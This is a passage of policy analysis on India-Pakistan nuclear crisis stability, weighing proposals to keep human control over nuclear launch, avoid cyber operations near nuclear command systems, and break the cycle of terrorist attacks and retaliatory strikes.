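Khan proposes that India and Pakistan publicly reaffirm that people will keep control of any nuclear launch. This should be easy because neither government has supported letting machines decide, although Pakistan wants binding international limits on autonomous weapons and India prefers voluntary ones. But the declaration would not address the harder problem, because a person is still in control when a commander trusts a machine's wrong warning or a field officer has been given authority to fire a Nasr. Khan also suggests that both sides refrain from cyber operations near nuclear command systems. This goes further, but a defender who finds an intruder in such a network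 cannot tell whether the intruder came to spy or to disable it.

Crisis Group's main advice is about terrorist attacks, which would be the trigger for a faster war. It says India should drop its policy of answering every attack with strikes, and Pakistan should enforce its ban on anti-India militant leaders and groups. Each step depends on the other, but India would have to give up its threat before it could see whether Pakistan was enforcing the ban, and Pakistan would have to move against armed militants at home with no assurance that India would hold back after the next attack.
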